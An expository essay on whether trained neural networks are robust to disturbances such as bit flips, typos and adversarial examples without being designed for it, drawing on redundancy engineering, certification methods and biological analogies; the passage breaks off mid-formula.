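# Natural robustness in learned systems: whether trained AI components withstand disturbance without being built to

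## Robustness and the ways engineers build it in

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep performing when something disturbs it. Engineers normally build it in by anticipating a specific disturbance, such as a failed part or a bad sensor reading, and adding a spare, a check or a safety margin to deal with it. Neural networks, the trained programs behind most current AI, learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules, yet they often withstand disturbances that nobody anticipated during design or training.

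Memory errors are a good example. A computer stores every number as a row of bits, and a high-energy particle or a decaying chip can flip one of them. Ordinary training does nothing to prepare a model for this. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) deliberately flipped one random bit per trial in three language models. The smallest, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, answered 85.2% of the questions on a science test correctly when intact, and 83.8% when a bit was flipped in its stored numbers as it read the question, although a few particular bits do far more harm.

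The question is whether a learned component, a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training, can be robust without anyone designing it to be, and how far one could rely on that robustness. Answering it requires some knowledge of what is inside a network, a quantitative definition of robustness, and an idea of what engineered robustness achieves.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network takes in a sentence or an image as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a large table of numbers, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and passes the new list on. Training sets the numbers in the tables, called weights, which then stay fixed. The network computes the numbers in the lists, called activations, afresh for every input. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, a flipped activation therefore spoils only one pass through the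 network, whereas a flipped weight stays wrong for the rest of the answer.

Most language models are transformers, a design that stacks some dozens of similar blocks (Phi-3.5-mini has 32). If h is the list of activations that reaches a block, the block passes on, in slightly simplified form,

h + F(N(h))

where F is the block's own computation and N is a normalisation step. The "h +" is the residual connection. Because of it a block only adds a correction to a running total, and if the correction is missing or somewhat wrong, the total from all the earlier blocks still gets through. Normalisation rescales the list to a standard overall size before the block works on it, so that a list that has grown too large does not make the block's own output grow with it. This is only a partial protection. One enormous value will take up most of the standard size, and the sound values shrink to almost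 nothing beside it.

Training adjusts the weights so as to lower a single number, the loss. For a language model the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next in the training text. An optimiser works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower the loss, moves all of them slightly, and repeats. With θ for the weights, x for an input, y for the right answer and L for the loss on one example, training looks for

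min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

where E stands for the average over the data. In this plain form nothing refers to damaged weights or altered inputs. A network that would collapse at the first flipped bit and a network that would carry on can have exactly the same loss, and training has no reason to prefer either.

Researchers often report a language model's loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a uniform choice among ten tokens. Perplexity reveals damage that a test score misses, since a model can keep giving the right answer while assigning it less and less probability. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), which studies bit flips in language models, counts a perplexity above 100 as a catastrophic failure.

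### Putting a number on robustness

A perturbation is a change to a network's input, weights, internal signals or training data whose effect on performance is measured. A network is robust to a class of perturbations if it maintains its performance under them, and resilient if its performance drops and then recovers. Fault tolerance is robustness to faults inside the component, such as flipped bits or dead units. These terms are definite only relative to a stated class of perturbations and a stated level of normal performance.

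Write A(f, δ) for the performance of a network f under a perturbation δ, and A₀ for the reference level, usually the performance of the same network when nothing disturbs it. For a class Δ of perturbations there are then two natural quantities:

average-case robustness = E[ A(f, δ) ] / A₀, with δ drawn at random from Δ

worst-case robustness = min over δ in Δ of A(f, δ) / A₀

For Phi-3.5-mini and its random flips, the average is 83.8 / 85.2, or about 0.98. The minimum over the same flips is lower, and random trials are a poor way to find it. Suppose that Δ has a thousand members, of which 999 do nothing and one reduces performance to zero. The average-case figure is 0.999 and the worst-case figure is 0, but a tester who tries fifty different members at random has a 95% chance of missing the harmful one. Which figure matters depends on where the perturbations come from. Cosmic rays strike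 at random, so the average is the relevant figure for them, provided that δ follows their real distribution. An attacker will search for the harmful member, so the worst case matters there. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, has a chapter on "probabilistic robustness", a training approach meant to balance the two.

Choosing the reference level takes as much care as choosing the perturbations. In *Algorithmic Robustness*, Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023) point out that a change in conditions can make the task itself harder, so that even a theoretically optimal system would do worse. Snow slows every driver, for example, so a self-driving car that loses ten points of performance in snow may be fragile, or it may be losing what any car would lose. Jensen and colleagues conclude that robustness is relative and a matter of degree, and that it usually makes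 most sense to say that one system is more robust than another.

Standards bodies use "robustness" and "resilience" somewhat differently, which can mislead readers who move between documents. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk framework, adopts an international definition of a robust system as one that performs about as well as usual "under a variety of circumstances". It doesn't specify the circumstances, and it treats "generalizability" as a synonym for robustness. Its description of resilience includes both withstanding an adverse event and returning to normal afterwards, so it overlaps with robustness as defined above. NIST is now revising the framework. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an overview of ways to assess neural networks, lists robustness and resiliency as separate properties, while a later draft in the same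 series cites a quality model that places robustness under reliability.

An older ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, reproduced in the systems-engineering glossary SEBoK under *Robustness (glossary)*, explicitly covers components as well as systems and requires them to function correctly under invalid inputs or stressful conditions. This is stricter than requiring them to maintain a level of performance. Jensen and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from robustness and assign them to security. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), leaves both the definition and the assessment of robustness underspecified.

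### Redundancy

An old answer to unreliable parts is to install more of them than the task needs. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed a scheme that they traced to John von Neumann. Three identical modules receive the same input, and a voter passes on whatever at least two of them output. Let p be the probability that one module works. The trio works if all three modules do, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The sum is

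3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.99 this gives 0.9997, so the chance of failure falls from 1% to 0.03%. The system needs three times the hardware and a voter to achieve this.

Triplication helps only when p is above 0.5. At 0.5 the trio is exactly as reliable as a single module, and at 0.4 it works only 35% of the time. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore advised against triplicating a whole computer that had to run for as long as its mean time to failure, since such a computer has only a 37% chance of running that long. If the designer divides it into 60 modules, triplicates each one and puts perfect voters between them, the chance rises to 95%. But voters also fail, and each further division adds more of them. With voting circuits that work 99.9% of the time, the designer needs 67 modules to reach 95%, and beyond about a thousand modules, further division lowers reliability.

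Engineers can protect a neural network by keeping three copies of its weights in separate memories and taking a majority vote on the outputs. Random bit flips strike the copies separately, so if one copy goes wrong, the other two outvote it. This guarantee is attractive because it holds whether the damaged copy's output is slightly off or nonsense.

All of this assumes that the modules fail independently. An event that disables several of them at once is called a common-cause failure, and even a modest share of such failures makes the calculated failure rate far too low. Suppose each module still fails 1% of the time, but half of those failures come from an event that disables all three, such as a power cut. The system then fails about 0.51% of the time, about seventeen times as often as the formula predicts, and adding more modules cannot bring the rate below 0.5%.

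An input that the network gets wrong is a common cause of failure for all its copies. Three copies with the same weights perform the same arithmetic on the same picture, so if one misreads it, all three do, and the voter passes on the mistake. The trio is therefore right on the same share of inputs as a single network. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, which lets the copies differ a little, but this gives limited protection. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a study of language models that must infer what their teammates know, found that copies of one model fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. When a teammate had received no hint, most samples fell back on the first answer in the list, a default that every copy shares.

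The natural remedy is to vote among different systems. Software engineers tried this long before language models, by having separate teams write the same program. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 versions and a million test cases for each. They concluded that the assumption of independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level", as quoted by Ganssle, an editor who writes on embedded systems. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) adds that the individual versions were extremely reliable, so sloppy work did not explain the joint failures.

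Trained models show the same pattern, perhaps more strongly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. For comparison, fifteen independent voters who were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority 98% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models, which are the ones a designer would want in the vote.

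Voting across networks with different architectures should give some protection against inputs altered to fool them, though much less than the formula for independent modules would suggest. Inputs altered to fool one network may also fool others trained independently, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) altered images to fool one classifier and tested them on eight others. The alterations carried over much better to the four networks of the same design than to the four built on a different one.

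### Adversarial training

Since copies do not help against a bad input, another approach is to change what the network learns. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a network gets it wrong. An image classifier that has had only ordinary training offers little resistance to them. Adversarial training confronts the network with such examples while it is still learning, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work has mostly followed:

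min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the designer allows the attacker to make. For images, these are often changes that move no pixel value by more than some small amount ε, for example 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The inner maximization searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization searches for weights that keep the loss low even then. Because the maximum is inside the average, each input gets its own worst change. This is harsher than applying one change to every input, as happens when a weight is flipped.

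Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The attack starts at a random point in S, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back into S if it has left, and repeats. Training then updates the weights using the altered image instead of the original. A small true maximum for an input would guarantee that no allowed change can fool the network there, but the procedure gives only the worst change it found. Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that this is close to the true maximum. When they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around a single image, it kept reaching much the same loss, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that other attacks that follow the gradient in the same way would not do much better, but, as they acknowledged,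 it does not rule out an isolated weak spot.

Their networks kept more than 89% accuracy under attack on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs. These figures have since improved a good deal. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 adversarially trained models. When attacks can change each pixel by up to 8 steps, the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.3% of images correctly under a standard battery of attacks, compared with 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On that benchmark, the robust models score on average 7.6 points lower than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, or 7.9 points lower if only exact matches count.

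The protection also extends no further than S. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, showed that training against one type of change gives no guarantee against others and sometimes makes the network more vulnerable to them. They proved that some trade-off must exist in a simple statistical setting, so better optimisation will not always remove it. When they trained a digit classifier against three types of change at once, it reached only about 50% accuracy under attack. They attributed part of the shortfall to training that hid useful gradients from the attacks without removing the weakness.

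Later measurements also suggest that training against one kind of perturbation may not protect against another. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points across ten leading robust models when the worst case is taken over several ways of measuring the size of a change. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) found that models trained for one size of perturbation degrade substantially at another. Malware detection is a less artificial case. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studied detectors that read a program as an image. Training them against small changes to every pixel gave no consistent protection against attackers who rewrote the program while preserving its function, and training against the rewriting gave none against the pixel changes.

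### Certification

An adversarially trained network has survived the attacks that people tried on it. Many earlier defences had done so too, until somebody tried a stronger attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that the prediction stays the same for every change up to a stated size. Exact proofs for neural networks were feasible only up to moderate sizes when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took a way around the problem. They left the network f alone and built a new classifier g on top of it:

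g(x) = the class that f is most likely to return for x + noise

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every pixel. In practice g runs many noisy copies of the image through f and returns the most frequent answer. This is again a majority vote, but each vote is based on a different input, which is why it can succeed where three copies of a network fail. To change the result, an attacker has to change the majority answer across the noisy images, and a small change to x barely shifts their distribution.

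The proof makes this exact. Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most likely class under the noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class for every altered input closer to x than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With two classes this reduces to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 0.5, a p_A of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and a p_A of 0.99 gives 1.16. On this scale a change of size 1 could alter a single pixel over its full range, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each.

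In the two-class case, adding δ to the input shifts the cloud of noisy images by δ. Where f switches from class A to the other class is unknown, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement that still gives A probability p_A before the shift. This is a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with the other class entirely on the side the cloud moves toward. After the shift, A has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ), which stays above one half exactly when |δ| is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the largest that these probabilities alone can guarantee, because some f that fits them fails just beyond it.

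The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it holds for networks of any size. Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. The certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, took 110 seconds. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 4σ, even when all 100,000 votes agree.

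More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures the image. Cohen and colleagues trained the network on noisy images to help it cope, but the smoothed classifier still loses accuracy as σ grows. At a radius of 0.5, a classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy correctly classified and certified 49% of their ImageNet test images. At a radius of 3, the share was 12%, achieved by a classifier with 44% ordinary accuracy.

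The certificate also applies only to g, the combination of network, noise and vote. The network f on its own may remain as easy to fool as before. The certificate also depends on the answers f gave during sampling. If a bit later flips in the weights of f, the theorem still holds, but for a different f with a different p_A, so someone has to draw new samples to check whether the old radius is still valid.

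## What it means for robustness to be unengineered

A useful definition of "unengineered" has to separate robustness that somebody set out to produce from robustness that resulted from decisions made for other reasons. It can't require that no human decision contributed, because people choose a network's architecture, training data, loss and optimiser, so no property of a trained network would qualify. Biologists have faced much the same problem with organisms, and their classification carries over to networks fairly well, though not completely.

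### Three origins of robustness in biology

Many mutations have surprisingly little effect. In yeast, up to half of the mutations that knock out an entire gene hardly affect fitness in the laboratory, as de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues noted in *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* (2003). They sorted the possible origins of this robustness into three classes. It is adaptive if natural selection favoured it for its own sake, because it reduced the harm from mutations. It is congruent if selection favoured robustness to the environment, such as heat, and the same mechanism happened to protect against mutations. It is intrinsic if it comes with the trait itself, so that an organism evolving the trait would probably have become robust anyway. Heat-shock proteins may be a case of congruence, because they help other proteins fold when a cell overheats and also seem to help proteins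 that a mutation has made unstable.

The classes mirror an old dispute about dominance among three founders of population genetics. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, and an individual with one working copy and one broken copy often looks the same as one with two working copies. Ronald Fisher thought selection had produced this effect directly, by favouring other genes that masked the broken copy. Critics objected that a masking gene's advantage is only about as large as the mutation rate of the gene it masks, which is usually too small for selection to act on. J. B. S. Haldane suggested that organisms evolved to make more of each enzyme than they normally need, as a safety margin for unusual conditions, so half the amount is usually enough. Sewall Wright thought dominance follows from the way enzymes work together, without any selection for it.

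Biologists have not settled which origin matters most. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* (Lehner, 2010) found a pattern that fits congruence, but *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* (Libiseller-Egger, Coltman and colleagues, 2020) found no such pattern across 489 metabolic models. A review, *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues, 2024), describes the question as highly contested. The classes are still useful because they clarify what the disagreement is about.

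### Robustness from a chain of enzymes

Kacser and Burns (1981), in *The Molecular Basis of Dominance*, gave Wright's idea its best-known mathematical form. A metabolic pathway is a chain of chemical steps, each carried out by its own enzyme. Let eᵢ be the activity of enzyme i. If no enzyme is near its maximum rate, each step resists the flow in proportion to 1/eᵢ, and the resistances add up like those of electrical resistors in series. The flux J, which is the rate at which the pathway turns out its product, is then

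J = C / (1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + … + 1/eₙ)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the enzymes. Take 20 enzymes, each with activity 1. The sum is 20. If a mutation breaks one of the two copies of a gene and so halves one enzyme, its term rises from 1 to 2, the sum rises to 21, and the flux falls to 20/21 of what it was. Losing half of an enzyme costs the organism about 5% of the product. In a chain of n equal enzymes the cost is 1/(n + 1), so longer chains are more robust to this kind of damage.

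This calculation does not involve mutations. The chain is long because the chemistry takes that many steps, and it would be just as robust if genes never mutated. This is the clearest available illustration of what intrinsic robustness would be.

The chain's robustness also has limits. If one enzyme is much slower than the rest, with activity 0.1 instead of 1, halving its activity reduces the flux by 26%, while halving that of any of the other nineteen reduces it by only 3%. And if a mutation removes any enzyme completely, its term becomes infinite and the flux drops to zero.

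Real cells often survive the loss of a part as well, for a different reason. Wagner's *Lessons from a genetic network about the causes of dominance* describes simulations by Edwards and Palsson of the central metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*. They deleted 48 reactions one at a time. Only seven deletions were lethal, and 32 reduced growth by less than 5%, although no two enzymes in the model could carry out the same reaction. One deletion blocked a branch that normally supplies about two-thirds of an essential molecule, but growth fell by only 1% because material could reach the same end product by another route. The formula for a single chain explains robustness to partial damage, but the layout of the whole network is needed to explain robustness to the loss of a part.

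Kacser and Burns's argument has drawn objections that matter for intrinsic robustness in general. It rests on a theorem about control coefficients. An enzyme's coefficient is the percentage change in flux divided by the percentage change in that enzyme. According to the theorem, the coefficients of a pathway add up to one, so most of them must be small in a long pathway. But mutations change enzymes in jumps, and Bagheri-Chaichian, Hermisson and colleagues, in *The control of phenotype*, showed that the theorem fails for jumps of any size in pathways where enzymes can saturate or where the raw material diffuses in at a limited rate. Even in the simple chain above, the twenty coefficients for halving an enzyme add up to 1.9 rather than 1. This doesn't affect the result there, since the flux formula gives the 5% directly, but it can matter a great deal in a pathway with saturation. An enzyme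 already running at its maximum rate will pass on half as much when a mutation halves it, however many other enzymes there are. Bagheri-Chaichian and colleagues found that mutations can also move control of the flux from one enzyme to another, so selection could have contributed to the robustness after all. *Allele Interaction*, a paper on how the two copies of a gene affect each other, adds that Kacser and Burns simply assumed that an individual with one broken copy has half the enzyme activity.

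An earlier critic had found that dominance need not arise if the maximum rates decrease from each enzyme to the next. Kacser replied that this arrangement was very unlikely to occur by chance. The reply seems fair, but it changes what "intrinsic" can mean, because the robustness is then typical of working pathways rather than common to all of them.

De Visser and colleagues generalize this with a picture in which every possible setting of an organism's parameters is a point on a map, and the settings that work form a high plateau. A mutation moves the organism a short way across the map. If the whole plateau is wide, almost any organism that reaches it will be robust, and the robustness is intrinsic. If the plateau consists mostly of narrow ridges, an organism will probably arrive on a ridge, where a small step leads over the edge, and it will become robust only if something moves it towards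 a wider part.

### From evolution to training

Training a neural network adjusts its weights until the loss is low. If nearly all low-loss weights tolerate a small disturbance, training will produce a robust network without any special effort. If only some do, the network's robustness depends on where training stops and what led it there.

For some perturbations, the analogy rules out one of the biological routes to robustness. De Visser and colleagues argue that the advantage of a mechanism that buffers mutations is, in most situations, proportional to the mutation rate. The corresponding rate in an ordinary training run is practically zero, because memory errors are so rare. Training therefore cannot have favoured tolerance of flipped bits for its own sake, unless somebody flipped bits on purpose. The tolerance that Huang and colleagues measured in Phi-3.5-mini must have come from something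 else.

The analogy breaks down over aims, because natural selection has none. A biologist who calls a trait adaptive means that selection favoured it, not that anyone intended it. Training has two possible counterparts to selection, what the training process favours and what the people running it are trying to achieve, and these can differ. *Evolutionary dynamics, evolutionary forces, and robustness* discusses "survival of the flattest", a result from some models of evolution with strong selection and high mutation rates, in which robust variants outcompete variants that grow faster. Something similar may happen in a neural network. The optimiser usually computes each step from a random sample of the data, which perturbs the weights, and weights on a narrow ridge of good performance are easier to dislodge than weights on a broad plateau. A biologist would call the resulting robustness adaptive,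 even though no engineer intended it.

Whether robustness counts as engineered depends on the designers' aims, since the question is whether it can arise without anyone designing it. Robustness to a perturbation is engineered if someone took a design or training step to obtain it. It is congruent if it is a side effect of a step taken for another reason. The biological definition of congruent robustness is narrower and covers only side effects of robustness to the environment. Robustness is intrinsic if it follows from learning the task at all, with no measure aimed at any perturbation. Unengineered robustness includes both the congruent and the intrinsic kinds.

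One weakness of this definition is that it classifies networks by their history, so two networks with identical weights could fall into different classes. But the history has practical consequences. People who engineer robustness usually specify a range of perturbations, test the network against it, and notice if a later change to the training recipe destroys the protection. Unengineered robustness has no such specification, and nobody is responsible for maintaining it.

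### A counterfactual test

The definition suggests an experiment. Would the property remain if one removed every step aimed at it? Let T be the full training procedure, design choices included, and let ρ(T) be the robustness of the resulting network to some class of perturbations, measured as a share of its undisturbed performance. Let T₀ be the same procedure without the steps aimed at those perturbations. Then

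unengineered part = ρ(T₀)

engineered part = ρ(T) − ρ(T₀)

Almost all robustness to adversarially altered photographs is engineered, because very little of it would remain without adversarial training. Ordinary training has no step aimed at random bit flips that could be removed, so T and T₀ are the same, and the whole 0.98 that Phi-3.5-mini retains counts as unengineered.

To separate congruent from intrinsic robustness, one can repeat the experiment and also remove the steps that served other purposes, as far as the network can still learn the task without them. The robustness lost in this round was congruent, and the rest is the best available estimate of the intrinsic part.

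The test removes every protective step at once because two steps may back each other up, in which case removing only one would change nothing even if removing both would be disastrous. The comparison also needs networks of similar ability, because a network that gives the same answer to every question will keep all of its poor performance however garbled the input is. Finally, removing a step usually means putting something in its place. For example, someone who removes a tenth of the documents from a training set must either train on less text or find replacements, and the two choices could give different results.

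The test is also expensive. Few people can afford to train a large language model twice to see what changes, so researchers run the test on small models or compare existing models that differ in several ways at once. Outsiders also rarely know every step in a commercial model's training, let alone the reason for each.

### Hard cases

Dropout is probably the hardest case for a definition based on aims. At each training step it sets a random share of the activations to zero, so that the network cannot come to depend on any particular combination of units. Its purpose is to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning something that works on new ones. Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *STLM Engineering Report* that dropout still prevents overfitting in language models with fewer than 100 million weights. But a dead unit also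 produces an activation of zero, so an engineer who wanted a network to survive dead units would train it in much the same way.

Under the definition, fault tolerance that results from dropout is congruent if the aim was to prevent overfitting, and engineered if the aim was to prepare the network for faulty hardware, even though the code may be the same. One can fairly object that this puts too much weight on the designer's intent, so it helps to also record whether training included the perturbation. Networks trained with dropout have been exposed to dead units millions of times and have presumably learned something from it, whereas no ordinary network has been trained with flipped bits. Robustness to a perturbation that nobody aimed at and that training never included is more surprising, and it is better evidence that robustness can arise by itself.

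Dropout also shows how unengineered robustness can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. Developers of large language models have increasingly left dropout out of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Such models typically see each document only once, so they have little opportunity to memorise. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models pretrained without dropout were better at predicting text, at a test of grammar and, after further training, at answering questions. With enough scale they were also easier to edit, meaning that a method for changing single facts in a trained model worked better on them. The suggested explanation is that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, so editing one copy leaves the others unchanged. If this is right, dropout gave networks redundancy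 that nobody had intended, and removing dropout for good reasons removed the redundancy too. The copies are still a hypothesis, inferred from how hard the models trained with dropout were to edit.

Residual connections are a clearer case of robustness that nobody aimed for, but a harder one to test. Researchers introduced them to make very deep networks trainable. As a side effect, they let a network get by without one block's correction, whereas in a plain chain of layers, a layer that outputs zero erases everything computed before it. Similarly, losing one enzyme blocks a single pathway but not a metabolism with other routes. This tolerance of missing blocks is unengineered because nobody aimed for it, and congruent because it depends on a design choice made for another purpose. Measuring how much of it comes from the connections requires comparing networks with and without them, but a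 deep network without them may not learn the task at all. One could use shallower networks that train either way, but results for six layers may not hold for sixty.

With spelling mistakes, the training data do the work. Language models learn from text that people wrote on the web, and people mistype. If a share q of the training passages contains typos, the loss is really

(1 − q) · E[ L on clean text ] + q · E[ L on text with typos ]

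An engineer who deliberately adds misspelled text to the training set minimises a sum of the same form, and the only difference is that the engineer sets q. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a study of how language models read scrambled words, cites earlier findings that noise in text degrades common neural models and that training on noisy text reduces the damage.

A model that reads misspelled questions well, after training on a web scrape that nobody prepared with typos in mind, has unengineered robustness to them. This robustness counts as intrinsic, because the task was to predict web text and some web text is misspelled. It is a rather uninteresting case, though, since typos were part of the training material, so they hardly disturb the model and coping with them is ordinary competence. To find out whether anything more is going on, one would have to remove the misspelled passages,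 train again and measure how much of the ability survives. Nobody seems to have done this at scale, and the indirect evidence is ambiguous. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) tested models on real typos from Wikipedia's edit history in six languages. All of them did worse on the misspelled text. The mT5 family held up best, which the study attributes to its massive training data, while noting that size was not the only factor. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) inserted typos into up to 16 tokens of questions that each model had answered correctly, and larger models retained more of their accuracy. More training data contains more typos as well as more of everything else, so these results are consistent both with learning from typos and with a more general robustness.

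Aims can be unclear even to the people who have them, as in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model writes out a long solution and receives a reward if the final answer is right. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, the model gets each one right 97% of the time, and any uncorrected slip spoils the result. The model then reaches the right answer in 54% of its attempts. If it learns to notice and repair half of its slips, it succeeds in 74%. The reward depends only on the final answer, but it still favours a model that corrects itself. In biology this would be a clear case of adaptive robustness. Here it is unengineered as long as the developers wanted only right answers, and intrinsic if they added nothing else, because recovering from one's own slips is part of solving long problems.

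Suppose the developers then notice the self-correction and keep the training recipe partly because of it. In later models the self-correction is at least partly engineered, but the first model is still good evidence that it can appear unplanned. Something like this has probably happened to many parts of the standard recipe. Researchers try many designs and keep the ones that work, so a design may spread because of a robustness that no one has identified. This process is closer to natural selection than to engineering, and the counterfactual test cannot easily detect it because there is no single step to remove.

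### Other meanings of "intrinsic"

In machine learning "intrinsic robustness" already has a technical meaning, which is almost unrelated to the one used here. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, used it for the best robustness that any classifier could achieve on a given task. In the notation of Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, slightly simplified, it is

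max over f in F of Pr[ f is right at every point within ε of x ]

where x is a random input and F is a set of classifiers. F has to leave out the perfect classifier, for which the probability is 1, so it usually contains all classifiers that get at least some share α of inputs wrong. An attacker succeeds whenever x is within ε of an input that f gets wrong. The most robust f is therefore the one whose mistakes are packed together so that as few inputs as possible lie close to them.

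Estimates of this ceiling vary widely. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 steps per pixel, Mahloujifar and colleagues found an arrangement of mistakes that left 81.9% of images safe. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott et al., 2021) raised the figure to 93.7% with a better search method. Zhang and Evans then argued that such figures are unrealistic because they ignore the labels. In a simple example with two bell-shaped classes, the best arrangement puts all the mistakes far from the boundary between the classes, where any sensible classifier would be right. Real classifiers tend to fail on images that people also find ambiguous. When Zhang and Evans required the mistakes to fall on images about as ambiguous as those that leading models get wrong, the ceiling fell to about 82% for classifiers with at least 8% ordinary error.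 The best trained model at the time reached 66%.

A ceiling of this kind is a property of the task and is very weak evidence about what training will produce. An ordinary image classifier has almost no resistance to these attacks, even on a task where the ceiling is above 80%. The ceiling would matter for unengineered robustness only if it were very low, because then no model could be very robust, whether or not it was built to be.

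"Intrinsic" can also suggest a stable trait that a model shows on every task, which is a separate matter from whether the robustness was engineered. Adversarial training could in principle give a model very general robustness, and a model could have unengineered robustness on one task and none on the next. The study of Wikipedia typos found that robustness depended partly on the task, which counts against treating it as a fixed trait. Whether a component is robust by itself or only in a particular setting is another separate question.

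A third use is almost the opposite of the one adopted here. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, present a training method called CoIPO that is meant to give language models "intrinsic" resistance to badly written prompts. They mean that the model copes without a spelling checker or another model to clean up the prompt first. To get there, they take a clean prompt, make a noisy version of it by changing characters, words or sentences, and add a clean prompt from an unrelated task. For each of the three, let p be the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of the correct answer to the first prompt. Training then lowers

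KL( p_noisy ‖ p_clean ) − KL( p_noisy ‖ p_unrelated )

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The noisy prompt comes to have the same effect as its clean version and a different effect from the unrelated one. On a benchmark of noisy prompts this gave an average accuracy 3.64% higher than CoIN, the previous best method of the same type.

This gain counts as engineered under the counterfactual test, since it exists only because someone built the noisy pairs and trained on them. The figures Yang and colleagues give to motivate their work are more informative about unengineered robustness. Replacing words in the prompts reduced Llama2-7B's performance by as much as 17.44% and Qwen2.5-7B's by 6.78%. Both models kept most of their performance, although the developers of either may have taken their own precautions against noisy prompts.

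## What evidence would support or refute the claim

Llama2-7B kept most of its performance when researchers replaced words in its prompts, but this alone does not establish that the model has unengineered robustness. Its developers may have prepared it for badly worded prompts, a comparable model might do just as well, and other replacements might have done more damage. A full argument needs four premises:

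1. The component keeps up its performance under a stated class of perturbations.
2. It does so better than a suitable reference.
3. No design or training step aimed at those perturbations, and training included no examples of them.
4. The test was as severe as the claim.

If all four premises hold, the component has unengineered robustness to that class of disturbance. The third premise is stricter than the definition, which excludes only deliberate aims. A model that learned to read typos from its training text would therefore not satisfy that premise.

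### Keeping up performance

The stated class of disturbances has to specify the amount of damage as well as the kind. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) compares shuffling the weights with adding noise to them, in networks that have only a fraction of the usual connections. On every dataset, shuffling lowered accuracy slightly faster at first, but with heavier damage the shuffled networks stayed more accurate. An experimenter who tested only one strength could have reported either ranking, so it is better to fix a range of strengths in advance and publish the accuracy at each one.

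The other common failure is the floor effect, in which a model near chance looks robust because it has little to lose. Suppose guessing scores 25% on a test. A weak model falls from 30% to 27% under some perturbation, and a strong one falls from 90% to 75%. The weak model has kept 90% of its score and the strong one only 83%, although the weak model has lost more than half of its small advantage over guessing. Subtracting the chance level c corrects this:

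(A(f, δ) − c) / (A₀ − c)

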